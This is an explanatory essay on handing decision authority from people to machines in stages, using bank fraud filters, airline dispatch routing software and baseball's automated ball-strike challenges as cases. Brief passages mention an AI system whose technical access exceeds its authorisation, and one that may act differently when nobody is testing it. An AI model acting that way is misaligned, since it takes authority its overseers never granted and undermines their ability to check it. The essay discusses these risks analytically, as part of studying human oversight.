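# Staged handover of decision authority from humans to AI and where it stalls

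## Decision authority and the four stages of handing it over

A staged handover transfers a decision from people to a machine in steps. Typically the machine starts as an adviser. Later it may rule on appeals against human decisions, then make the decision subject to human correction, and finally decide alone. Organisations in several fields have taken some or all of these steps. In airline dispatch, the planning and monitoring of flights from the ground, software still advises. In baseball, a camera system rules on balls and strikes when someone appeals the umpire's call. Moderation software on social platforms decides first. In tennis, electronic line calling makes the final decision on whether a ball landed in or out. In financial trading, machines decide within limits that people set.

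A handover transfers decision authority, which is the standing to make a decision that takes effect unless someone entitled to change it does so. It can be located by asking who decides first, whose decision stands if nobody does anything more, who may change it, and who answers for it afterwards. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research done jointly by people and AI systems, similarly treats authority as a matter of who may turn a recommendation into a consequential action. Under this framework, authority attaches to particular actions, so one system may be allowed to propose one thing, carry out another and stop a third. A stage therefore describes a decision, and the same system can be at different stages for different decisions.

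### The four stages at a bank

Suppose a bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments and has software that can spot them.

At the **advisory stage**, the machine recommends an action, but a human decides whether to take it. For example, software flags a payment, and a clerk decides whether to freeze it. If the clerk is away, the payment goes through despite the flag.

At the **backup stage**, a human decides first, and the machine's ruling replaces that decision if someone invokes it. For example, a bank clerk freezes a payment on her own judgement, the customer demands that the software review it, and the software's finding becomes the bank's decision. This arrangement would be unusual in a bank but is natural in sport. It would offer customers very little if only the bank's supervisors had the right to invoke the machine. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*,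 which deals with automation that switches in and out during a task, calls this right "invocation authority" and notes that a human can hold it, a computer can hold it, or the two can share it by suggesting and approving.

At the **primary stage** the machine decides first, and its decision stands unless a human changes it. The software freezes the payment within a second, and the payment stays frozen until a clerk lifts the freeze, probably because the customer has called.

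At the **sole stage**, the machine's decision is final, and humans can only set its rules and limits or switch it off. If a bank's system freezes a payment, for example, nobody at the bank can lift the freeze. Staff can raise the threshold for later payments, but the customer must find another way to make this one.

| Stage | Who decides first | Whose decision stands by default | Who may change it | Who answers for it |
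|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Clerk, after the software's proposal | Clerk's | The clerk's superiors | Clerk and bank |
| Backup | Clerk | Clerk's, until someone invokes the software | The software, once invoked | Clerk for the first decision, bank for the ruling |
| Primary | Software | Software's | A clerk with the right to override | Bank, and the clerk for any freeze she reviews |
| Sole | Software | Software's | Nobody, for that payment | Bank, and whoever set the rules |

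When the advisory and primary stages are hard to tell apart, it helps to ask what happens if the human does nothing. A system that freezes a payment unless someone objects within 30 seconds is at the primary stage, even if its on-screen message is worded as a request.

The last column never lists the software, because a program cannot compensate a customer or lose a banking licence. A person or organisation answers for the decision at every stage, but is further removed from it as the software takes over. At the advisory stage the clerk answers for a payment she looked at, while at the sole stage a manager answers for thousands of payments that no employee saw.

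### Accuracy and workload are separate matters

None of the four questions is about how good the machine is. A fraud filter that is right 999 times in 1,000 can stay at the advisory stage for years, while a crude rule that freezes every payment above a fixed sum can have sole authority. Accuracy may be a good reason to grant authority, but somebody still has to grant it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same separation for AI agents, meaning software that pursues a task through many steps using tools such as a web browser. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without its user, and treats this as a design decision independent of capability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

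The share of the work that a machine does is an equally poor guide to its authority. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), written about supply chains, distinguishes authority, which is what decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it carries them out. Suppose the bank's software screens a million payments a day and refers 300 to clerks, but cannot freeze any itself. It does nearly all the screening, yet has only advisory authority over freezing. It has final authority to let the other 999,700 payments through, because no clerk will ever see them. The bank could truthfully say that a human makes every decision to block a payment, even though it has handed over most of the authority that matters.

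### Formal and effective authority

Each of the four questions has two answers, one under the rules and one in practice. Formal authority belongs to the party the rules allow to decide, and effective authority belongs to the party whose judgement settles the outcome in practice. The distinction comes from the economics of the firm. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they called "real authority".

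An official in a benefits office might sign every recommendation a software system makes without opening the file. Under the rules, the office is at the advisory stage, because no claim succeeds or fails until she signs. In practice, the software's recommendation determines every outcome, so the office is effectively at the sole stage. Her signature is no check on today's claims, but it puts a name on the decision if it goes wrong, and she could still start reading the files tomorrow.

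A colleague who reads every file carefully may also sign every one, because the recommendations happen to be sound. Both officials then approve 100% of cases, so counting approvals cannot show what each would have done with a bad recommendation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, adds that the person needs competence and time. It also notes that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, giving it more effective authority than the rules grant.

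It is tempting to call the first official lazy. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests she may be perfectly sensible. In it, a superior must choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. Let *p* be the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and *q* the chance that her subordinate does. Her own favourite project pays her *B*. The subordinate's favourite pays her α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If she is informed, she chooses for herself. If only he is informed, she does best to approve what he proposes, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

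*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B* − the cost of investigating.

A small increase in *p* is therefore worth (1 − α*q*)*B* to her, before counting the effort of looking. With α at 0.9, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that figure from 0.55*B* to about 0.15*B*. The better informed the subordinate is, and the closer his interests are to hers, the less she gains by looking. He decides the outcome with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, despite having no formal authority. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also increase the subordinate's influence over decisions, and both are common in a benefits office.

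Skipping a check that isn't worth making is different from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when a check would be worthwhile. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Skipping checks sensibly also depends on α, and an official who has stopped reading the software's recommendations has stopped collecting evidence about whether they still serve the office's purposes.

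The model applies only partly to machines. Much of Aghion and Tirole's case for delegation is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule is more motivated to find good projects, which doesn't apply to a fraud filter. Their account of "contingent delegation" transfers better. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop the work later, but doing so is burdensome, so she intervenes only when letting it continue would be worse for her. This closely resembles the primary stage. If lifting a freeze takes a clerk 20 minutes, wrong freezes on small payments will tend to stand, even if the rules allow the clerk to lift them.

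Humans may lose real authority even when they read carefully. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI in management decisions, draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still formally sign off. The bank's clerks are in this position, since the software chose the 300 payments they examine.

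### The older scales

Engineers devised scales for how work is divided between people and computers decades before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and most later scales derive from its ten levels of automation. The table follows the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report on how far to automate the work of American controllers, and adds the closest of the four stages to each level.

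| Level | What the computer does | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None: the handover has not begun |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Advisory |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | Primary |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Primary if the human can undo the action, otherwise sole |
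| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | As level 7, with less chance of correction |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | As level 8, with less chance still |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human | Sole |

The four stages keep the scale's direction and its most important boundary, between levels 5 and 6, where the system stops needing a person's approval and instead acts unless the person objects. They drop the gradations on either side. This omits distinctions that matter, because people can lose effective authority when the system reduces a full set of options to a short list, and they can hardly override a system that does not inform them. But these distinctions concern how well people can use their authority, which is easier to examine separately than to build into the definition.

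The stages also include a case missing from the scale, the backup stage, in which a human decides first and a machine can review and overturn the decision. At every level from 2 to 9, the computer proposes or acts, and the human approves, vetoes or finds out. Levels 7 to 9 also don't specify whether the human can reverse what the computer has done, which is the most important detail for questions of authority.

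The National Research Council cautioned that the levels were qualitative and relative. It thought they best suited choosing actions, and proposed separate scales for gathering information and for carrying actions out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) went further in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, splitting automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and performing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree. At the bank, software might collect the customer's location and spending history, compute a risk score, and freeze the card as soon as a clerk clicks a button. Three of the four functions are then fully automatic, but the bank is still at the advisory stage because the stages describe only how the action is chosen.

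*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces this tradition from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation to the five levels of Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer's only control is an emergency off-switch, so that level is a strict form of the sole stage. The approver's level is mixed, because the agent asks permission for certain consequential actions, over which it has advisory authority, and does everything else without asking.

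### Triggers, stalls and reversals

A **trigger** is an event or pressure that moves a handover from one stage to another. For the bank, it might be a wave of fraud too fast for clerks to follow, or a competitor's lower losses. A handover can skip stages. The bank would most likely go straight from advisory to primary, and a new firm with no clerks could start at the sole stage.

A **reversal** is a step back to an earlier stage. It can be temporary, as when the bank suspends automatic freezes for a weekend after a faulty update; partial, as when it returns only large payments to the clerks; or permanent. A reversal is broader than an **override**, in which a human replaces a single machine decision. A clerk who lifts a freeze overrides the software, but the software can still freeze the next payment.

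**Assurance** is evidence and argument that a system is fit for the authority it holds. One established form is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. Feng and colleagues propose a companion to it, the "autonomy case", in which a developer would show that an agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. A system can satisfy one without satisfying the other. For example, a filter may be accurate enough to freeze payments but still be able to close accounts because of a forgotten permission. Alignment assurance is harder to provide, because it concerns whether a system pursues the aims its principals intend, including when nobody is testing it.

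A **stall** is a lasting stop at one stage although a further step is technically possible. A stall may be sensible. The National Research Council rejected the idea that the availability of a technology is in itself a reason to automate, and held that tasks with more uncertainty and risk should stay at lower levels of automation. It contrasted passing an aircraft to another controller, which has predictable consequences, with sending an instruction to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may get it wrong. Aghion and Tirole, working from their own premises, reach the compatible conclusion that a superior should keep the decisions that matter most to her, those on which she cannot trust the subordinate, and those she already understands very well.

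Other stalls are harder to justify. A bank may keep clerks approving freezes only because nobody has revisited the procedure since the software was poor, and the delay harms its customers. Feng and colleagues warn that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they acknowledge that some tasks may be so complex that users cannot follow them and may introduce errors when they intervene. Stopping short of the sole stage in such a task makes the decisions worse.

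## Airline dispatch, where software advises

Before a flight departs, an airline dispatcher picks the route, sets the fuel load, and checks winds, weather, military airspace and airport conditions. She then follows the flight until it lands. Alaska Airlines has about 100 dispatchers in one operations centre in Seattle, and each typically had around 20 flights to route, as Karen Kwon reported in *Aerospace America*. Software now suggests many of their routes, but it cannot dispatch a flight.

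### Who may release a flight

Each flight needs a dispatch release, a document that authorises it to depart. US law makes the airline responsible for the control of its domestic flights, and the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing each one (*Responsibility for operational control*, 2014, section 121.533 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, and cancel or replan it if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks it cannot continue safely.

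The eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* go further by forbidding anyone to start a domestic flight "unless an aircraft dispatcher specifically authorizes that flight" (section 121.593), except after a stop of up to an hour at an airport already named in the release. Section 121.595 applies the same requirement to flag operations, which are mainly scheduled international flights. The dispatcher must be thoroughly familiar with the weather along the route. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the dispatcher and the captain may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for her but may not delegate the authority to dispatch.

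These rules keep dispatch at the advisory stage, because if the dispatcher does nothing, the aircraft stays at the gate. The word "specifically" also seems to rule out a standing approval, such as one for every clear-weather flight from Seattle to San Diego. The wording dates from 1964 and wasn't written with machine learning in mind, but a system that released flights unless somebody objected would violate it. Either signatory alone can stop a flight, however, and nothing in these sections prevents an airline from letting software hold one back.

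Even in the United States, supplemental operations, which are mostly charters and other unscheduled flights, do not need a licensed dispatcher. Section 121.597 instead requires specific authority from a person whom the operator has put in charge of operational control, so a human must still decide on every flight. An advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that the operator must list such people under section 121.537. The captain, rather than a dispatcher, must know the weather.

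European rules, unlike American ones, do not require a licensed dispatcher to share responsibility for a flight. IATA's *Flight Planning in the Digital Age* (2024), a white paper from the airlines' trade association, describes two arrangements that may persist in different regions. In one, dispatch is the primary decision maker, and in the other it supports the crew. Neither gives the decision to software. Aircraft IT (2026) describes a European example in which a weather-alert system notifies dispatchers of flights that storms will affect, and the dispatchers reroute or replan them.

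### From stored routes to Flyways

Before Alaska adopted its current software, dispatchers collected winds, weather and airspace restrictions from many separate sources. Pasha Saleh, then the airline's director of flight operations, told Kwon that they flipped between some 19 browser tabs. They rarely had time to build a route from scratch. Kahn (2021) reports in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* that they chose from a short menu of "canned routes" that colleagues had worked out in advance, perhaps one from Seattle to Boston for a westerly wind and another for a southerly one. These stored routes already limited dispatchers' choices before the airline used AI.

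Flight-planning programs such as Jeppesen's JetPlanner Pro and Lufthansa Systems' NetLine added computation to dispatch. Most optimise one flight at a time, according to Phillip Buckendorf, who runs a competitor, Air Space Intelligence. His company's product, Flyways, estimates where every other aircraft will be that day, predicts congestion and weather, and looks for routes that suit the airline's whole fleet. It can also revise a route several times in the two hours before take-off, whereas dispatchers used to choose the route only once.

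When the dispatcher starts planning, the Flyways software alerts her to possible improvements, such as a small change of path that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. She accepts or dismisses each one. If she dismisses one, the software prompts her for a reason, and the developers use the answers to improve later suggestions. They filter out some of this data because a system that learned to copy dispatchers perfectly would have no improvements to suggest.

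Alaska tested Flyways for six months from mid-2020 on a small part of its schedule. Dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions. The airline saved 5.3 minutes of flying time per flight and 480,000 gallons of fuel in all, which avoided about 4,600 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. It signed a multiyear contract starting in January 2021.

Saleh gave Kahn two main reasons for the refusals. First, Flyways might route an aircraft straight at a storm because it predicted that the storm would be gone by the time the aircraft arrived, and the dispatcher might prefer to go around. Second, the FAA, which runs air traffic control, prefers airlines to use certain routes, and dispatchers knew it might reject a more efficient alternative.

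Developers can add the FAA's preferences to the software, but refusals over storms are harder to eliminate. A dispatcher could fully accept the software's forecast and still refuse its suggestion, because Flyways looks for savings in time and fuel, while she has to sign a statement that the flight is safe. Accepting the suggestion would save the airline a few minutes of fuel if the forecast is right, but she would share responsibility for sending an aircraft into a thunderstorm if it is wrong. Better forecasts would reduce these refusals, but some would probably remain.

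### What an acceptance rate measures

The software had no formal authority, and would have had none even if the rate had been 99% instead of 32%. The rate is useful evidence about effective authority when it is low but nearly useless when it is high, as with the two benefits officials who both signed every recommendation.

Let *g* be the share of suggestions that are good, *a* the fraction of good ones that a dispatcher accepts, and *b* the fraction of bad ones. Then

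acceptance rate = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*.

The airline observes the total but needs to know *a* and *b*. Suppose 10 suggestions in 1,000 are bad. A dispatcher who refuses exactly those 10 has an acceptance rate of 99%. A colleague who refuses 10 at random has the same rate, but on average accepts 9.9 of the 10 bad ones. A low rate at least rules out rubber-stamping. In 2020 dispatchers rejected two suggestions in three, so their own plans usually prevailed, but they may still have been refusing the wrong suggestions. An acceptance rate of 33% is consistent with perfect judgement if only a third of the suggestions were good, and also with accepting every third suggestion without reading it.

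An airline could separate these cases by checking whether the storm had cleared on the refused routes, or by planting flawed suggestions in a simulator and counting how many of them dispatchers catch. The approval rate alone cannot separate them, and neither can comparing rates across systems. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes a different tool, which offers airlines new routes when bad weather disrupts their planned ones. At Houston it identified 3,870 candidates in the 2025 fiscal year, with an airline approval rate of 62%. That is almost double the Flyways figure, but an airline facing a long delay has more reason to approve a new route, so the difference is weak evidence about who was in charge.

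The acceptance rate also excludes any influence the software has before it makes a suggestion. Flyways now gathers the weather and traffic data that dispatchers plan from, and that display may help them draw up better routes themselves.

Alaska's fuel figures are consistent with something like this having happened, though they don't establish it. The trial saved 480,000 gallons in six months, a rate of 960,000 a year, on a small part of a schedule that the pandemic had already cut. Kwon reported savings of 2.7 minutes per flight and 6,866 metric tons of carbon dioxide between January and September 2022, equivalent to roughly 950,000 gallons of fuel a year. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that the airline put the figure at about a million in August 2026. The annual saving has therefore barely changed, although the airline expected it to grow as flying recovered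 and more dispatchers used the system. Perhaps the trial covered unusually promising flights, or perhaps dispatchers still refuse most suggestions. Dispatchers may also have become better planners, leaving the software less to improve. A current acceptance rate would help a little in choosing between these explanations, but none appears to be public.

### The same company's software at the FAA

Flyways still only advised dispatchers in 2026. Bret Peyton, who manages Alaska's network operations, told Rose that it suggests routes that might be more efficient but does not decide which one to use. He said dispatchers had been sceptical but accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. Air Space Intelligence now also works with Delta Air Lines and United Airlines.

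ASI's largest new customer is the US government. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reports that the FAA gave the company a 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026. The contract covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre, including a planning tool called SMART. According to the agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, so they may discover conflicts only when aircraft are already at the gate or in the air. SMART is meant to find those conflicts earlier and propose changes to routes and departure times.

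*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that SMART began operating around Washington on 21 September and covered all 22 of the country's en-route control centres by 10 November. By then it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons each. SMART is also at the advisory stage. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, it produces scheduling recommendations that FAA staff consider passing along, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge.

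That did not fully reassure members of Congress. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published in October, the signatories complained that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some frontline staff had heard of the tool only days before it arrived, or not at all. In a November letter, 24 House Democrats asked how the FAA had validated SMART, what would happen if it failed, and whether the agency had retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. They also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the ground stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

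The lawmakers' questions about validation and training are reasonable even for a system that only advises. A bad recommendation can do harm if hurried staff accept it, and staff given only a few days' notice are poorly prepared to spot one.

SMART may also affect how much protection dispatchers' independence provides. Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, told Kwon that AI in route planning probably draws less scrutiny than AI in an aircraft's own electronics, partly because the FAA reviews the routes. That review is a weaker check if the airline and the FAA both rely on one company's predictions, because both could miss the same mistake. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor*, reported that the FAA was also negotiating a possible equity stake in Air Space Intelligence.

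### Why dispatchers still decide

Alaska bought Flyways mainly to cut emissions, as part of a plan to reach net zero by 2040, and saving fuel also saved it money. The FAA wanted less congestion. These goals were enough reason to bring in better advice, but advice alone largely met them. Suppose dispatchers still accept a third of the suggestions, saving a million gallons a year. Accepting the rest would save another two million if they were just as good, which is less than 0.3% of the 750 million gallons that Alaska burned annually before the pandemic. The true gain would probably be smaller, since dispatchers presumably refuse the worse suggestions more often. There is also little hurry, because a dispatcher has a couple of hours to consider a route, whereas a pilot has seconds to obey a collision-avoidance command.

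The law is the clearest obstacle to giving the software more authority, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people also make the decisions at charter operators and European airlines, which work under different rules. Shared liability probably matters more to the individual dispatcher, who would answer for the software's mistake and gain little from its success. Evidence about the unions is thinner. Saleh told Kwon that the airline had made sure "from day one" that the dispatchers' union knew Flyways was not there to remove jobs. This shows that management expected resistance, but it doesn't show that the union blocked anything. Saleh and Buckendorf both said they had no plans for a fully autonomous version.

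The companies also have a regulatory reason to keep the software advisory. Buckendorf told Kwon that Flyways needs no additional FAA oversight because it only assists people in an existing process. If it released flights itself, its makers would have to persuade the FAA to change the rules and then produce far more evidence of safety, and the gain would be only a fraction of a percent of the fuel bill.

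A dispatcher's approval may add little on routine flights in good weather, so automatic release would be easiest to defend there. IATA's white paper comes closest to proposing this but stops well short, envisaging automatic filing of flight plans in step with an airline's schedule. Filing only sends the plan to air traffic control and does not authorise the flight to go, as release does. The paper also foresees software requesting changes to a flight's path in the air, with the dispatcher's or crew's approval. It predicts that the dispatcher's job will grow into that of a "flight manager", and it recommends making dispatch the primary decision maker. Under the present American rules, an airline that filed its plans automatically would still need two signatures to release each flight.

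## Baseball's strike zone, where the machine rules on appeal

Baseball lets its software replace a human decision, a power that airlines have withheld from theirs. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind the catcher must call it a strike or a ball, depending on whether it passed through the strike zone, an invisible region above home plate. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls earn a "walk" to first base. In Major League Baseball (MLB), the umpire still makes these calls, but since 2026 players have been able to appeal to the automated ball-strike system (ABS), whose ruling is final.

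### How the system judges a pitch

The rulebook describes the zone as a solid column above the plate, which is 17 inches wide. If any part of the ball enters the column, the pitch is a strike. The top of the zone is halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, and the bottom is just below the kneecap, both measured as the batter stands ready to swing. The zone therefore differs between batters and can shift whenever a batter crouches.

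ABS uses a simpler shape. According to MLB (2025), 12 cameras around the field track the ball, and a computer checks whether any part of it touches an upright rectangle in the middle of the plate. The rectangle is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or about 19 to 39 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter.

The tracking is good but imperfect. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), a study of MLB's experiments that draws on interviews with league executives, cites league officials' estimate of a median error of 0.17 inches. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading website Umpire Scorecards, notes that the challenge system appears to allow no margin for error. If so, the system can overturn an umpire's call over a distance smaller than the tracking's typical error.

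Leagues have used the automated ball-strike system (ABS) in two ways. Under full ABS, the computer judges every pitch the batter doesn't swing at and sends the call to the umpire's earpiece, and the umpire announces it. If nobody may change that call, the handover has reached the stage where the machine alone decides. Under the challenge system, which resembles one that tennis used for line calls, the umpire calls every pitch, and the call stands unless the batter, pitcher or catcher immediately taps a cap or helmet to appeal. Coaches and teammates may not help. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. An animation on the scoreboard shows the result, and the process takes about 15 seconds.

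The challenge system is at the backup stage, and players have the right to invoke the machine. That right can cause disputes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the first manager ejected for arguing over ABS had complained that the opposing pitcher took too long to ask for a review.

### From the Atlantic League to the majors

Television helped prompt the change. In 2001 MLB began using cameras to evaluate its umpires, and the sports network ESPN began drawing a strike zone on its broadcasts, which soon let viewers see mistakes that the umpire could not. According to Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025), league officials, television audiences and fans on social media pressed umpires to be more accurate and consistent.

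MLB first tried ABS in July 2019 in the Atlantic League, an independent professional league, where a laptop turned radar coordinates into calls (Sports Business Daily, 2019). MLB extended the trials to a low-level minor league in 2021, some ballparks in Triple-A (the level just below the majors) in 2022, and all of Triple-A in 2023. The trials began with full ABS, and MLB added the challenge system in 2022.

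In 2023 and the first months of 2024, Triple-A used full ABS in the first three games of a typical six-game week and challenges in the last three. On 25 June 2024, MLB dropped full ABS in Triple-A and kept only challenges. It then tried challenges in major-league spring training and the All-Star Game in 2025. A committee of owners, players and an umpire approved them for every major-league game from 2026.

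Triple-A therefore moved back from the sole stage, where the machine makes every ball-strike call, to the backup stage, where it rules only on appeal, before the major leagues had given the machine any authority. MLB had tested the final stage first and decided against adopting it.

### What the Triple-A alternation showed

The alternation amounted to a natural experiment because the same teams played in the same ballparks under both systems within a few days. Baseball America's *Triple-A Pitch Data Shows Robo Ump Strike Zone Didn't Work As Hoped* (2024) compared the results.

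| Measure | Full ABS, 2023 | Challenges, 2023 | Full ABS, 2024 | Challenges, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches that were strikes | 60.57% | 62.40% | 61.37% | 61.96% |
| Walk rate | 12.30% | 10.45% | 11.78% | 11.01% |
| Strikeout rate | 22.61% | 23.87% | 22.81% | 23.39% |
| Home-run rate | 3.07% | 2.80% | 3.30% | 2.84% |
| Earned runs allowed per nine innings | 5.18 | 4.73 | 5.21 | 4.86 |

In 2023 full ABS produced one extra walk for about every 54 batters, or more than one per game. Walks are among the duller events in baseball, and MLB was trying to make games livelier.

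MLB assigned the systems by day of the week, not at random, so part of the gap could have come from teams using different pitchers early and late in the week. But the gap in walks fell from 1.85 percentage points to 0.77 after MLB raised the top of the machine's zone between the two seasons. The weekly schedule stayed the same, so it cannot easily explain the fall. The gap in home runs, however, grew between the seasons.

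The most likely explanation for the extra walks is that umpires had been calling a different strike zone from the machine's. Baseball America found that in challenge games, pitchers could still get strikes called on pitches slightly outside the official zone, and players on both sides expected those calls. Full ABS called those pitches balls, which left pitchers a smaller zone to work with, and more batters walked.

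Full ABS removed individual mistakes, but it also replaced a customary strike zone that pitchers and batters had learned with a new one. The rulebook defined a zone but made the umpire's judgement final, so for more than a century the zone in practice had been whatever umpires called. The machine's zone also differed from the rulebook's, because MLB had chosen its dimensions.

### Rewriting the zone for the machine

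Wang and colleagues trace how MLB kept changing the definition of the strike zone. In 2019 it programmed the machine with the rulebook's three-dimensional zone, and players complained about curveballs. A curveball drops so steeply that it can clip the zone at the front of the plate and still be far too low to hit when it reaches the batter. The rulebook makes this a strike, but umpires usually called it a ball. Umpires told MLB that if they started calling such pitches strikes, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". MLB replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat one and moved it back from the front of the plate until, by 2023, it was at the middle. Fewer curveballs then counted as strikes.

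MLB widened the automated strike zone from 17 inches to 19, then returned it to 17 after the wider zone brought a surge of strikeouts in Triple-A. It set the top of the zone at 56% of the batter's height in 2021 and 51% in 2022. Late in 2023 MLB tried to follow the rulebook by setting the zone from each batter's stance, but the tracking data had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, and the results were unreliable. In 2024 MLB went back to basing the zone on height, with the top at 53.5%.

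Some of these changes had little to do with accuracy. MLB wanted more balls in play, which required fewer strikeouts and walks. When it shrank the zone to reduce strikeouts, walks rose. The final zone was slightly smaller than the one umpires were calling and slightly reduced strikeouts in tests.

In July 2024 MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, said the technology was accurate to a hundredth of an inch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpire challenge system could be tested next spring training* (2024). League officials later gave a far less optimistic estimate. Even with perfect tracking, MLB would still have had to decide which strike zone to enforce.

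### Why players wanted an appeal and not a replacement

People in the game preferred challenges. Associated Press' *MLB switching to challenge system full-time for robot umpires experiment at Triple-A* cited a June 2024 memo in which MLB said 61% of staff and players preferred the challenge system and 11% liked full ABS. In September 2025, Michigan Public reported different figures from a summer 2024 poll of Triple-A players and field staff, with 54% for challenges, 8% for full ABS and 38% for human umpires alone. By Michigan Public's figures, 92% wanted a human to make the first call. The two reports may describe different rounds of polling. Fans were less opposed to the machine, but Wang and colleagues report that only 23% of them chose full ABS, against 47% for challenges and 30% for umpires alone.

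The Triple-A players' opinions deserve some weight because they had tried both systems, but they also had interests to protect. Catchers practise "framing", which means receiving a borderline pitch so smoothly that the umpire calls it a strike. Many people in baseball admire this skill, but it has value only because umpires make mistakes. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, measured what happened to framing in the Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), South Korea's top league, which adopted full ABS in 2024. Under human umpires, a catcher one standard deviation better than average at framing saved about 4.5 runs a season. Under ABS the figure fell to 0.7, and the remaining differences between catchers were indistinguishable from chance.

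Challenges leave most of the value of a catcher's framing intact. In Triple-A in 2025, players appealed only 3% of the calls they could have appealed and under 7% of those at the edges of the zone, according to MLB's *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026). A catcher who frames well can also tempt the batter into wasting a challenge.

The umpires' union is a less convincing explanation. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that union protections under federal labour law could be a significant hurdle to full automation, though it notes that umpires would still be needed for calls around the bases. But the fact that the union could be a hurdle doesn't show that it stopped anything. Several MLB executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full ABS because it would spare them public scrutiny of every call.

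Owners held a majority on the approving committee, which had six owners, four players and one umpire, but Manfred called the players' strong preference "a key factor" in the choice of system. MLB seems to have stopped at the backup stage mainly because players wanted it to. It may still go further. In May 2024 Manfred described challenges as the right form of ABS "at least as a starting point", and in July 2026 he told reporters that MLB was "letting the dust settle" before considering anything further (Newsday, 2026).

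### What a 54% overturn rate measures

In the first major-league season with ABS, players made 10,557 challenges, about 4.35 per game, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) gives success rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. Catchers have the advantage of seeing the pitch from almost the same place as the umpire.

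It would be easy to conclude that umpires are wrong more often than not, but players challenge only calls they suspect. Let *e* be the share of all calls that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong calls that players challenge, and *r* the share of correct calls that they challenge. Then

overturn rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported in April that players were challenging 2.6% of ball-strike calls. If that rate held all season, the machine overturned about 1.4% of all calls. This is a minimum for the umpires' error rate, because it leaves out unchallenged mistakes. Players caught a fifth of the mistakes if umpires were wrong on 7% of calls, or a tenth if they were wrong on 14%, and 54% of challenges would have succeeded in either case.

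The same caution applies to individual umpires. In a game on the opening weekend, players challenged eight of C.B. Bucknor's calls, and the machine overturned six. Those six were mistakes by the machine's standard, but an umpire makes about 150 such calls in a typical game, and the challenges are weak evidence of how accurate the rest were.

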